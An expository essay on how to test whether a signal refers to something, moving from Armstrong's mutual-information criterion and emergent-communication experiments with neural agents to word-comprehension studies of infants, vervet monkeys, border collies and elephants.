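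Mutual information also ignores which word goes with which thing. An agent that says "dog" for every cat and "cat" for every dog gets a full bit. This measure suits a linguist who faces an unknown language and can't assume anything about its words. But it would be odd to reward a chatbot that is supposed to speak English for swapping the two words.

### Thermostats and burglar alarms

Armstrong applied the criterion to an old dispute about whether a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. The philosopher John Searle argued that it doesn't. Armstrong thinks the trouble is that the thermostat's internal variable matches the temperature only in a narrow set of environments. In a laboratory, the current that reaches it from the thermometer rises and falls with the room's temperature, but in an ordinary house the match no longer holds if the sun falls on the thermometer or somebody replaces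 the wire. The thermostat's state still predicts the current in its wire very well, so the thermostat is more accurately described as measuring current.

A person who badly wants to know the temperature can measure it more reliably than a thermometer left alone, because she can notice that the thermometer is in sunlight and move it into the shade. Her feeling that the room is hot is a poor guide in almost all conditions, since a fever or a walk in from the cold will change that feeling even if the room's temperature stays the same.

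In 2019 Armstrong switched to an example about burglars, in *syntax vs semantics alarm better example than thermostat*. The feature x is now whether anybody is inside a greenhouse. A door alarm goes off when opening the door breaks a circuit, so a thief who climbs through the window doesn't trigger it, but a gust of wind might. A heat-sensing camera works in more situations, but a thief can paint over the lens, and a bear would set it off. The camera also fails in some situations where the alarm works. A thief who paints the lens and then walks in through the door sets off only the alarm. A human guard is harder to fool than either device. Armstrong adds that even a superintelligent guard would fail in some very contrived environments, so no symbol is perfectly grounded.

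Mutual information depends on how often each environment occurs, and someone has to choose those frequencies. If burglars nearly always use the door, the door alarm is an excellent symbol for "intruder". Armstrong would give more weight to simpler environments and to those that fit what we believe about the world, which is reasonable but still leaves a lot to choose. A tester who picks the environments can make a signal look almost as good or as bad as they like, so a score means little without a description of the environments used.

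### Rabbits that no experiment separates

Quine argued that behaviour leaves several assignments of reference equally good. The criterion quickly rules out some rival readings. If "gavagai" might mean that a storm is coming tonight, a few weeks of observation will show that it predicts rabbits much better than storms. But in every environment that the speaker will ever meet, the word predicts undetached rabbit parts exactly as well as it predicts rabbits. It is therefore a symbol for both, and the two readings count as synonyms over that set of environments. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, says that in this sense they mean the same thing.

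An experimenter might one day devise a scene that separates them. Even then, the speaker's answer may not reveal what the word meant all along, because he may be deciding on the spot how to extend it.

Quine could agree with nearly all of this, but Armstrong adds that the remaining readings aren't worth choosing between. Armstrong's attitude seems right for anyone who wants to predict what a speaker will say, since a translation that never goes wrong does no harm. Readings that agree in every scene so far but differ in a later one are harder to handle. Armstrong imagines an agent that has seen only white rabbits. Its word may mean "white rabbit", or it may mean "rabbit" while the agent also believes that all rabbits are white. The agent behaves the same way in both cases until it sees a brown rabbit.

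### Networks that invent their own signals

A network that has read a great deal of text may have learned little about a word beyond which other words it usually appears with. To avoid this, some researchers let networks invent their own signals. They mostly build on a game that David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world, but a receiver doesn't. The sender picks a signal, the receiver responds with an action, and both win if the action suits the state.

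In an example from The Philosophers' Magazine, a sexton wants to warn the American colonists whether the British are invading by land or by sea, but he and the colonists have not agreed on signals. He has one urn for land and one for sea, each starting with one ball that shows a single lantern and one that shows two. He draws a ball from the urn that matches the invasion and hangs the number of lanterns it shows. The colonists have an urn for each signal and draw a ball from the matching one to choose their response. After a success, everyone returns the ball they drew and adds another of the same kind, which makes that choice more likely next time.

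If half the invasions come by land, and the sexton and colonists settle on one lantern for land and two for sea, the lanterns carry 1 bit of information about the route. The opposite code would carry 1 bit too. The sexton could also end up hanging one lantern whatever he sees, in which case the signal carries 0 bits and the colonists can only guess. With three or more states, players can get stuck on a partial code in which one signal covers several states.

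Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had two neural networks play the game with 100 photographs of each of 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car. In every round, both networks received the same two photographs, which showed different concepts. The sender was told which one was the target and chose a symbol from a list of 10 or 100. The receiver was given the symbol and the two photographs in random order, and had to choose the target.

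Each network outputs probabilities, and the program draws the symbol and the choice of photograph from them. If the receiver chooses the target, both networks get a reward of 1, and training adjusts their weights to make the choices they just made more probable. The networks share no weights, and training does not specify what any symbol should stand for. After training, every pair won at least 99% of its test rounds.

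To find out what the symbols stood for, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each. They compared these groups with 20 familiar categories, such as weapons and mammals. A perfect match would give a "purity" of 100%. The best sender reached 46%, compared with about 19% for shuffled symbols. A sender with a simpler design used only two symbols, apparently one for living things and one for non-living things, though the split was fairly noisy.

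Lazaridou and colleagues then changed the game so that the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The details of one photograph no longer helped, so the networks should have needed something more like "dog". The networks still won most rounds, and purity rose slightly, in one set-up from 41% to 45%. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents were coordinating on general properties. In that set-up, however, purity's margin over shuffled symbols fell from 23 points to 21.

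### Winning with pictures of nothing

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt both games and added a control. They took agents trained on photographs and tested them on pairs of random-noise images, which contained no objects.

| Training game | Test: same photographs | Test: different photographs of the same kinds | Test: noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
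| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Both kinds of agent did better on noise than on the test that was supposed to require concepts. A square of noise contains no dog, so the agents must have had a way to win that didn't involve dogs. This is the same problem as with the black cats. On photographs, a symbol could go with a kind of object or with some low-level property of the image, and testing on noise separates the two.

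The control shows that the agents could succeed without concepts, not that they did so with photographs. A person who calls photographs "dog" and "car" could also tell noise images apart by saying "the one with the dark corner". Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore went beyond a behavioural test and looked inside the networks. For every pair of images, they computed how similar the two were in the sender's internal numbers, in the receiver's, and in the input. The sender's and receiver's similarities correlated at 0.98, so the two networks grouped images in nearly the same way. But each correlated with the input at only 0.33, even though the input came from a network that had already learned to classify photographs. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

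Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the symbols stood for familiar concepts. The evidence from the different-photograph game is more mixed, since images from broad classes such as mammals were slightly more alike in the sender's representations than in the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni also swapped which noise image was the target and found that the sender's top-ranked symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. They concluded that the sender compares the two images instead of describing one. This evidence seems weaker, because a sender with a separate name for every image would also change its symbol. Keeping the target and changing the other image would have been a better test.

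Facebook's summary of the work, *Toward a deeper understanding of the way AI agents see things*, presents the result as contradicting the earlier findings of shared concepts. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) describes it as less surprising, because the agents can win by turning the low-level content of an image, perhaps even its pixels, into a short code, and the reward doesn't discourage this. That study used a harder game, in which the receiver picks the target out of 128 images, and looked for changes that make the code depend more on what an image depicts. According to *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), most studies of invented signals don't investigate whether the agents share an interpretation, as long as they coordinate.

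### Signals that nobody listens to

In the photograph game the receiver has no other clue to the target, so when a pair wins 99% of its rounds, information must be passing between the two. In richer games, agents can also do well by ignoring each other. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished two things that have to happen before anyone can speak of communication:

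- **Positive signalling:** an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does.
- **Positive listening:** at least one message would make the other agent behave differently than no message would.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent chose an action, and a payoff table that changed every round determined both rewards. Before acting, the agents took turns sending a message. The researchers measured signalling by the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. The agents seemed to announce what they were about to do. The researchers then trained new agents with every message replaced by a random one before it arrived, so that the real messages couldn't affect anything.

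| Training condition | 2 actions each | 4 actions each | 8 actions each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random message delivered instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message weights left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

(The values use natural logarithms; multiplying by 1.44 converts them to bits.) The agents' messages matched their actions just as closely when no other agent could receive them. Messages and actions came from the same internal layers, which had learned to sort situations by the best action, so almost any output computed from those layers will correlate with the action, even if the output's own weights are random. When separate networks produced the messages and actions, the correlation nearly vanished.

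An observer who watched only the sender would have built a convincing dictionary of these messages and seen no sign that they had practically no effect on the other agent. Lowe and colleagues tested whether that agent was listening by changing the message and recording whether its action probabilities changed. The message made practically no difference in 89% of the games with two actions per agent and in 99.9% of those with eight. Further tests suggested that the messages were redundant, because an agent could predict its opponent's action about as well from the payoffs.

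Listening without signalling is just as misleading. Suppose a sender chooses between "ba" and "di" by tossing a coin, and the receiver turns left at "ba" and right at "di". The messages fully determine which way the receiver turns but carry no information about the world. They might still be useful, as when a coin toss decides which of two drivers crosses a narrow bridge first. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak requirement and proposes stricter versions. A later survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), defines the term even more loosely, so that an agent counts as listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it. Another survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), treats a high causal influence of messages as sufficient for communication, but the coin-toss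 example suggests that this criterion is too weak.

Cutting off the messages to see whether the agents do worse is unreliable too, because a network may fail simply because it has never received an empty message. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training a fresh pair without the channel. They also found that the mutual information between messages and replies can be zero even when the listener is using the messages. Suppose one agent truthfully announces its action, and the best reply is left in half the games and right in the other half, depending on the payoffs. In each game the announcement determines the reply, but across all the games any announcement is followed by left and right equally often, so the mutual information is zero. Their measure avoids this by calculating the message's influence on the reply within each game before averaging.

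Even with both signalling and listening, two agents may not share a vocabulary. In the photograph game, the sender never receives and the receiver never sends. *Emergent Language* calls a system symmetric if an agent uses a word the same way in both roles. Without symmetry, the agents only have separate codes for separate occasions. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) focuses on this problem. Its agents receive new words from outside instead of inventing them, and it tests whether a word becomes a stable link that works in both directions and for the whole group. For larger groups, *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) measures the probability that two agents produce the same symbol for the same scene. This measure detects differences in vocabulary that mutual information can't. If one agent says "ba" for cats and "di" for dogs, and another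 does the reverse, each agent's words carry a full bit about the animal, but the two never use the same word for it.

### Controlled scenes and translated codes

Photographs differ in so many ways that nobody can list all the properties a symbol might stand for. Künkele and Dobnik (2025), in *Learning to Refer*, shortened the list by generating 3D scenes of simple objects that differ in shape, size and colour. The sender received cut-out pictures of the objects, with the target first. The receiver saw the whole scene and spread its probability over a grid of 196 squares. Its score was the share of probability on the nine squares around the target. Künkele and Dobnik trained baseline receivers with a sender that produced random messages, and separately trained receivers on English descriptions.

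| Scene | Random messages | Best invented code | English descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target and one other object | 62% | 96% | 95% |
| Target and four others | 50% | 84% | 92% |
| Target and six to nine others, different only in colour | 42% | 68% | 95% |

The baseline is much higher than the roughly 10% a receiver would get by picking one of ten objects at random, or the under 5% that a uniform spread would put on the target. The target can probably be partly identified from the scene alone, because it is always unique there and the other objects needn't be. Without the baseline, a score of 42% for ten objects would have looked like communication.

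In the colour scenes, the target has the same shape and size as everything around it, so a helpful message must carry information about colour or a property that goes with it, such as brightness. Success on these scenes is therefore better evidence of what the symbols track than a perfect score on photographs. But only two of the settings that Künkele and Dobnik tried beat the baseline on these scenes. The receiver had no trouble with colour when the words were English, so the hard part seems to be agreeing on a code. Künkele and Dobnik leave analysing what individual messages mean to future work.

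Another way to find out what a code means is to try to translate it. UniReps' *Neural Babel*, a 2025 project, used worlds of five objects and rules, such as "not red" or "red and circle", that select some of them. A speaker network receives the objects and the selection and produces a list of 12 numbers. A listener network receives these numbers and one object, and predicts whether the object belongs to the selection. The listener was right 99.56% of the time. A third network then learned from more than a million examples to translate the numbers into rules. It recovered the exact rule in 38% of new cases, or 43% counting any rule that selects the same objects.

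The 38% is an unfair measure of the code, because the speaker never receives the rule. If the red objects in a world are exactly the circles, nothing in the speaker's input shows whether the rule was "red" or "circle", and the two are synonyms over that world, in Armstrong's sense. The 43% is a fairer measure, but it is still far below 99.56%. Some of the gap comes from the translator, since only 61% of its outputs were well-formed rules, and 71% of those picked out the right objects. The code may account for some of the rest. Messages for the same rule in different worlds were only moderately alike, with an average similarity of about 0.25, where identical messages would score 1. The speaker probably mixes in details of the particular world, which the listener can use but a dictionary of rules leaves out.

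Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, translated codes into English without paired examples, using machine translation methods that learn from separate collections of text in the two languages. They found that codes were easier to translate when the games covered more varied content. But a translator that has learned what English looks like can produce a plausible sentence for a message that means something else, so somebody still has to check the sentence against the scene.

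### Who chose the variables?

Armstrong's criterion starts with an X and an x and measures how well they match. A reader of his post objected that this assumes a way of dividing up the world. Another wrote that the gap between symbol and meaning is already closed once there are variables to compare, since a child knows how to use a cup long before it has a word for one. Armstrong admitted that he had taken the variables as given.

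The objection is strongest when X is something inside the agent. A network's internal numbers include a version of the whole image, so an ingenious observer can compute from them a variable that predicts cats, even if the network doesn't use it. In Armstrong's human example, a man feels fear and disgust together only when he is cold. An observer can call this combination "cold" and use it to predict the temperature, although the man has no such concept. A behavioural test is less exposed to this problem because the agent picks its own signals and the observer only has to record them.

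The objection still holds for the choice of x. Researchers can use mutual information to rank the candidates they have thought of, but not to find the ones they have missed. Lazaridou and colleagues compared the symbols with categories like "mammal" because people sort things that way, and no one had listed "whatever distinguishes these two squares of noise" as a candidate.

### Could the signal be wrong?

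Smoke carries information about fire, and a tree's rings carry information about its age, but neither refers to anything the way a word does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains the difference in terms of falsehood. If smoke means fire in this natural sense, there is a fire wherever there is smoke, but the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is healthy. Many philosophers regard the ability to misrepresent as essential to representation, as the encyclopedia's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* also points out.

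Mutual information does not account for mistakes, because we can explain away any error by giving the word a different meaning. Take 100 scenes, of which 50 contain a dog, 10 contain a fox at dusk and 40 are empty. An agent says "dog" for all the dogs and all the foxes. Most people would say it was wrong ten times. But its word carries 0.61 bits about whether there is a dog, and 0.97 bits about whether there is a dog or a fox, which is the full uncertainty about that second question. By Armstrong's criterion the word is a better symbol for "dog or fox", and on that reading the agent never made a mistake.

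Philosophers know this as the disjunction problem, a name that goes back to Jerry Fodor's work in the 1980s. They have proposed several ways to say which causes of a signal count towards its meaning:

- **Normal conditions.** Only what triggers the word in good light and at a reasonable distance counts, which excludes the foxes at dusk. But then the word might just as well mean "dog in good light", and it isn't clear why it should still mean "dog" when the light is bad.
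- **Function.** A column of mercury responds to both temperature and air pressure, and whether it is a thermometer or a pressure gauge depends on what it is for. Evolution could give a rabbit's brain cells the function of detecting dogs. Critics reply that cells which respond to anything that looks like a dog would have kept the rabbit alive equally well.
- **Learning.** A word means whatever the teacher trained it on, and later uses can be wrong. Fodor objected that a pupil who mistakes a fox for a dog the day after the last lesson would have made the same mistake the day before it, so the pupil may have learned "dog or fox".
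- **Dependence.** Fodor's own proposal was that foxes trigger the word only because dogs do, and not the other way round. Critics answer that an electrode in the brain could trigger it without any help from dogs.

None of these has won general agreement. The appeal to function can fail to settle what a trained network's signals mean, even though the reward defines exactly what they are for. In the photograph game, the reward is for picking the right picture. A code for low-level image properties serves that purpose as well as a code for dogs, so the function gives no reason to prefer "dog" as the meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also holds that reference requires more than correlation, but argues that at least some language models meet the further requirement.

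Armstrong could reply that his criterion was not meant to find a signal's one true meaning. The tester chooses x and counts an error whenever the signal mispredicts x. That is enough to decide whether to rely on a burglar alarm, but it defines errors by the tester's standard rather than the agent's.

A behavioural test can reveal a little more if the tester brings the fox closer, turns up the light and asks again. If the word meant "dog or fox at dusk", the speaker might well say no this time, but he would have no reason to take back his first answer. If he does take it back, he is treating it as a mistake. Similarly, Armstrong's person with the thermometer corrects her estimate once she learns that the thermometer has been standing in the sun. No information would make the thermostat do that. The sender in the photograph game sends one symbol per round and cannot revise it, so it has no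 way to show that it got something wrong.

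## How are such tests run on infants and animals?

Six-month-olds, dogs and monkeys can't give an answer in words or take one back, so researchers have to work with what these subjects do anyway, such as looking, fetching or running away. They then have to find out what else could have produced the right response. The standard warning about how easily they can miss another cause is the case of a horse.

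### Clever Hans and blind testing

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, five times for three plus two. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, seems to have believed that Hans could count. Hans also answered correctly when strangers asked the questions, which made a secret signal from the owner unlikely.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans, a horse that answered questions by tapping his hoof, in some trials where the questioner didn't know the answer and others where Hans couldn't see the questioner. Hans failed under both conditions. Pfungst then watched the questioners and saw that they leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof after asking a question, and straightened up a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst found it hard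 to suppress these movements himself, even after he knew about them.

Asking experimenters to keep still is therefore not enough. In a blind test, the person handling the subject doesn't have the information that could leak, or the subject can't see or hear that person at the critical moment. In a double-blind test, whoever scores the responses doesn't know the right answer either.

### Babies and pictures

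Bergelson and Swingley (2012), in *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, showed 33 infants pairs of photographs, one of a food and one of a body part. Each infant sat on a parent's lap, and the parent said something like "Look at the apple" while a camera below the screen tracked the infant's eyes.

A mother who sees the apple on the left may turn towards it without noticing, like the people who questioned Hans. Bergelson and Swingley therefore had the parents wear visors that hid the screen. They heard each sentence over headphones and repeated it, so they knew the word but not where the picture was.

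Babies also prefer some pictures to others. An infant who likes looking at a picture of hair may look at it whether her mother says "hair" or "banana". To cancel out any constant preference, the researchers took the share of her looking time that went to the hair when her mother said "hair" and subtracted the share that went to it when her mother said "banana".

The difference averaged 0.074 and was positive for 26 of the 33 infants. This means the infants spent about 54% of their looking time on the named picture, compared with the 50% expected if they understood nothing. The effect is small, but a split at least as uneven as 26 out of 33 would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries. The parents had not expected this result. When the researchers gave them a list of 395 words and asked which ones their child understood, the most common answer was none.

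Each infant heard each word only three times, so the experiment can't show which words a particular infant knew. It also doesn't show that "apple" covers the same things for the infant as for an adult. The infants hadn't seen the photographs before, so they had at least extended the words beyond the apples and bananas at home.

The same two researchers got the result again with new words and video clips in *Early Word Comprehension in Infants* (2014), which tested 49 infants aged 6 to 16 months. But *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations* (Steil, Friedrich and Schild, 2021) found that 42 infants looked no more at the named picture than at the other one. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because an unfamiliar man spoke the words, in German.

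But Steil and colleagues also found that infants did better when one of the two words was much more common than the other. This suggests a rival explanation that neither the visor nor the subtraction rules out. An infant might sort both sounds and things into very familiar and less familiar, and look at the very familiar thing when she hears the very familiar sound. She would then often pick the right picture without having linked that word to that thing. Using pairs of equally common words would rule this out.

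### Whose eyes to follow

An infant who has linked "apple" to apples may have only associated a sound with a sight that often accompanies it. Baldwin (1993), in *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference*, designed a test in which this explanation predicts the wrong answer.

Forty-eight infants aged 14 to 19 months heard made-up names for new toys. In one situation, the experimenter looked at the toy the infant was already looking at and named it. In the other, she looked at a different toy and named that one. In this second situation, an infant who connects a new word with whatever is in front of her should attach the name to her own toy, while an infant who takes the word to be about what the speaker is looking at should attach it to the experimenter's toy.

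Later, half of the infants heard questions such as "Where's the peri?" and the other half heard "Where's the one you like?" The second question was a control, because an infant who was just picking her favourite toy would choose the same one whichever question she heard.

| Age | Names the toy the infant is looking at | Names a different toy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14–15 months | No stable link | No |
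| 16–17 months | Learned | No |
| 18–19 months | Learned | Learned |

Baldwin's 14-month-olds may have failed to learn a name because they had only a few minutes with each new word. The six-month-olds who knew "banana" had heard it at home for months.

*Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents* (Pilley and Reid, 2010) describes an experiment in which Baldwin also separated word and object in time. The experimenter looked into a container, said "It's a modi", and immediately gave the infant a toy from a second container. Ten seconds later, the infant received the toy from the first. Infants still took "modi" to name the toy from the first container, although the other toy had followed the word more closely.

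Another way to test for mere association is to teach children a word using only a picture. Researchers did this with children of 18 and 24 months, then offered them the picture and the real object. If the children had only associated the word with the picture, they should have chosen the picture. Instead, they took the word to refer to the real object. Control experiments showed that they weren't just choosing any new real object.

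More recently, Luchkina and Waxman (2025), in *Semantic priming supports infants’ ability to learn names of unseen objects*, tested whether infants can learn a word without seeing its referent. They showed infants several familiar things of one kind, such as fruits, and then used a new noun for a hidden object. Afterwards the infants heard the noun again and saw two unfamiliar objects, only one of which was of that kind. The 15-month-olds favoured the object of that kind, but the 12-month-olds didn't. Neither object had been paired with a word before, so the older infants must have learned something about the noun's meaning from the earlier words and pictures.

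### A new word for a new thing

Three- and four-year-olds who have never heard of chromium can still bring the tray that isn't red when asked for "the chromium tray, not the red one". To test infants, Halberda (2003), in *The development of a word-learning strategy*, showed them a familiar object, such as a car, next to an unfamiliar one, a phototube, and had a voice tell them to look at "the dax".

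Infants may look at a phototube simply because it is new. Halberda therefore measured how long they looked at it before any word, and counted only the increase. At 17 months, hearing "dax" made infants look at the phototube more. At 16 months it made no difference, and at 14 months it made them look more at the car. A preference for new objects would not explain why the same word shifted the younger and older infants' gaze in opposite directions.

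An infant can pick the phototube just by noticing that "dax" isn't the word for a car, without learning the phototube's name. To test whether the infant has learned the name, an experimenter has to ask for the dax again later, with other unfamiliar objects present.

### Alarm calls with no predator

Vervet monkeys in Kenya's Amboseli National Park make different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Other vervets then run into the trees, look up or look down, respectively. But a monkey that runs into a tree may be reacting to the sight of the leopard or of other monkeys running, rather than to the call.

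For *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980) recorded more than a hundred vervet alarms and played some of them back when no predator was around. The loudspeakers were hidden in bushes, according to Allen (2013) in *Information and uncertainty in meerkats and monkeys*. The vervets ran into trees for leopard alarms, looked up for eagle alarms and looked down for snake alarms.

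The calls seem to convey more than the caller's degree of fear, which might be greater for a leopard than for a snake. The researchers varied the length and loudness of the recordings, and this did little to change the monkeys' responses. Degree of fear also seems a poor explanation for why one call makes them look up and another makes them look down.

It is harder to determine whether the leopard call means "leopard" or "climb!", because a monkey that runs up a tree has responded correctly to either. Eagle alarms give a little evidence against a simple command, because vervets sometimes look up at the sound and sometimes run into bushes. Still, "take cover from above" would translate the call just as well.

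Young vervets give leopard alarms to various mammals, eagle alarms to many kinds of bird and snake alarms to snakelike objects. With age and experience, they narrow these calls to leopards, martial eagles and pythons.

Fischer (2020) discusses a reanalysis of the original recordings, which suggests that the calls may be less closely tied to predators than people had thought. Males also give "leopard" alarms when two groups of vervets confront each other. When researchers played such calls during confrontations and at quieter times, the monkeys took precautions against a predator only at the quieter times, so they use the situation as well as the sound. In Armstrong's terms, the call is a good symbol for a predator over one set of environments and a worse one over another. Snowdon reviewed forty years of work on other species and found that clear predator-specific alarms are rare.

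An experiment on elephants resembles these tests. In *Bee Threat Elicits Alarm Call in African Elephants*, King, Soltis and colleagues (2010) first played the sound of disturbed bees to elephants, which retreated while making low rumbles. When the researchers played the rumbles alone to other elephants, they shook their heads and also retreated, further and faster than from control rumbles.

### Two calls for the same event

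Playback shows that a call is enough to trigger the response, but not whether the monkeys group calls by sound or by what the calls are associated with. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth tested this in 1988 using habituation, animals' tendency to stop reacting to something that happens repeatedly without consequences.

Vervets make two different-sounding calls, a "wrr" and a "chutter", when they meet another group. Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played one monkey's wrr with no other group in sight, until the listeners hardly looked towards the loudspeaker. Then they played the same monkey's chutter. The listeners should have paid attention again if they had only got used to the sound of the wrr, but ignored the chutter if they had stopped believing that monkey's reports of other groups.

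The listeners mostly ignored the chutter. To check whether they were just tired of loudspeakers, the experimenters also played a chutter from a different monkey, and the listeners attended to it. Listeners also responded to an eagle alarm from a monkey whose leopard alarms had been played repeatedly, so they had not stopped believing that monkey about everything.

| Repeated call | Test call | Reaction to test call |
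| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrr | Chutter, same monkey | Weak |
| Wrr | Chutter, different monkey | Recovers |
| Leopard alarm | Eagle alarm, same monkey | Recovers |

This comes close to a test for synonyms that doesn't require asking questions. The last row makes it convincing because it shows that a change of topic matters when the speaker stays the same. Campbell's monkeys, from West African forests, group an even wider range of sounds together. They responded to the type of predator whether they heard an eagle's shriek, an eagle alarm from another Campbell's monkey, or one from a Diana monkey, a different species.

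None of this shows whether the call means "another group is here" or "get ready for another group". To find out, an experimenter would have to get the listener to do different things with the same referent. Experimenters can't do this with a vervet and a leopard, but they can with a dog and a toy, for example by asking the dog to touch the toy with its nose.

### Chaser and the thousand toys

In 2004 researchers reported that Rico, a border collie, could fetch more than 200 objects by name. The psychologist Paul Bloom doubted that Rico understood the words as names, because the dog might have taken "sock" only as an order to fetch the sock.

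Pilley and Reid bought another border collie, Chaser, and trained her for four or five hours a day over three years. She learned names for 1,022 toys, most of them cloth animals. To exclude a Clever Hans effect, they put 20 random toys in a bedroom while the trainer stayed in the living room and asked for them one by one. The trainer couldn't see the dog or the toys until Chaser came back with one. A dog that fetched at random would average one right in each set. Chaser got at least 18 right in each of 145 such tests. She also fetched 46 out of 50 correctly in an auditorium with about 100 students, who had chosen the toys.

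That is a very large vocabulary, but it does not answer Bloom. A dog with 1,022 separate fetching orders would get the same scores.

Pilley and Reid therefore used three commands: "take" (pick up in the mouth), "paw" and "nose". They paired these commands at random with three toys, called Lamb, Lips and ABC. Chaser had never encountered the toys with any of these commands. The experimenter knelt behind a cloth barrier and couldn't see what Chaser did. Three people later watched the video with the sound off and wrote down which action she performed on which toy. They then turned the sound on and compared their notes with the commands.

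Chaser was right in all 14 trials. Pilley and Reid compare this with guessing, which would be right one time in nine. Bloom's hypothesis is a more interesting rival. If Chaser heard "Lamb" as "fetch Lamb", she should have got five right, because only five of the 14 requests were for "take". The trials covered all nine combinations of name and command, and she got each one right at the first attempt. It's hard to see how she could have done so without treating the name and the command as separate.

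The evidence on categories is weaker. Chaser fetched all eight balls when they were mixed with eight other things, and did equally well with "Frisbee" and "toy". The toys didn't look different from the non-toys, and Pilley and Reid suggest that she grouped them by use, since she could play with one kind and not the other. But she had carried the toys in her mouth and had never handled the non-toys, so "toy" might have meant something like "thing I know" to her.

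To test new words, the researchers put one new toy among seven familiar ones and asked for it by a name Chaser had never heard. She brought it in all eight tests, though at first she stood among the toys and needed encouragement. In earlier tests that used only familiar names, she had never picked a new toy, so a simple preference for novelty can't explain her choices. She could work out what a new name referred to, but without practice she soon forgot it. When asked to pick the same toy from among other unfamiliar ones, she succeeded eight times out of eight immediately afterwards, five out of eight after ten minutes, and once out of eight after a day.

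### Do dogs extend words as people do?

A dog that agrees with us on the names of its trained toys may still extend those names to new objects differently than we would. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* tested this with another border collie. Children who learn a new word for an object tend to extend it to other things of the same shape. The researchers taught the dog made-up names and then offered him objects that matched the original in some respects but not others. After brief training he extended the names to objects of similar size, and after longer training to objects of similar texture. Testing him only on the original objects would not have revealed this difference from children.

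Tempelmann, Kaminski and Tomasello (2014), in *Do Domestic Dogs Learn Words Based on Humans’ Referential Behaviour?*, gave four word-trained dogs tests like Baldwin's, in which the dogs had to rely on the speaker's behaviour because the word and object were never presented together. No dog passed all the tests reliably, and only one showed some skill. The sample was small, but a dog may know many names and still have learned them differently from an 18-month-old.

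Most dogs fall far short of Chaser's level, and in laboratories they often fetch named objects no better than chance. But a dog that fetches the wrong object may be bored or prefer the other toy. *Your dog understands more than he or she shows signs of* (2024), by Marianna Boros, Lilla Magyari and colleagues, describes a test in which dogs didn't have to do anything. While electrodes on the dog's head recorded brain activity, 18 owners named a toy and then held up either that toy or a different object.

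The method relies on violation of expectation, which researchers also use with AI models that predict video. In people, an object that doesn't fit the preceding word changes the brain's electrical signal, and the change peaks about 400 milliseconds after the object appears. The timing has to be exact, so in the dog study the owner stood behind a pane of glass whose opacity the experimenters could control, according to CodeProject's *Dogs brain activity shows they recognize the names*.

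The dogs' brain signals differed depending on whether the object matched the word. Sample reports that the difference was larger for the words that owners thought their dogs knew best. This suggests that the dogs weren't just more excited by some toys than others, and that the word had probably led them to expect a particular object. The test measures brain signals rather than behaviour, but it does show that a dog's failure to fetch an object is poor evidence that it doesn't know the word.

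Baldwin also required more of infants than expectation, which an association between a sound and a toy would produce. IFLScience's *Dogs can understand nouns and link words with objects in their minds* reports that the researchers describe the dogs' words as standing for single objects, not categories.

### Elephants that answer

Chaser learned human words, but nobody has a dictionary for the calls that animals produce themselves, so a researcher studying those calls is in the position of Quine's linguist.

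*African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls* (Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues, 2024) analyses rumbles from wild elephants in Kenya for which observers had noted the caller and the addressee. The researchers trained a program to predict the addressee from the sound of a call. It was right for 27.5% of 437 calls, compared with 8% when they scrambled the sound measurements.

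Many elephants called only one or two others, so the program could often have predicted the addressee from the caller's voice alone. Pardo and colleagues therefore compared calls made by the same elephant, so that differences between callers' voices could not affect the result. Two calls to the same addressee were more alike than two calls to different addressees, even when both addressees had the same kind of relationship to the caller, such as mother and calf.

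They then played recordings to 17 elephants. Each heard two calls from another elephant, one originally addressed to the listener and one to a different elephant. The elephants approached the loudspeaker sooner after the call addressed to them, answered sooner, and made about 2.4 times as many calls. One called eight times and approached after the recording addressed to it, but called only once and stayed away after the other. Only one elephant clearly showed the opposite pattern.

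So the calls carry information about the addressee, and the addressee uses it. Many of the networks with invented codes didn't manage both this signalling and this listening. But this doesn't show that the calls are names. In *Elephants may call each other by name* (Neme, 2025), the zoologist Yossi Yovel objects that somebody might always greet one friend with "hi" and another with "hey". A program would find that the greeting predicts the friend, even though neither greeting is a name. The playback doesn't rule this out either, since the friend could well recognise how that person usually greets her.

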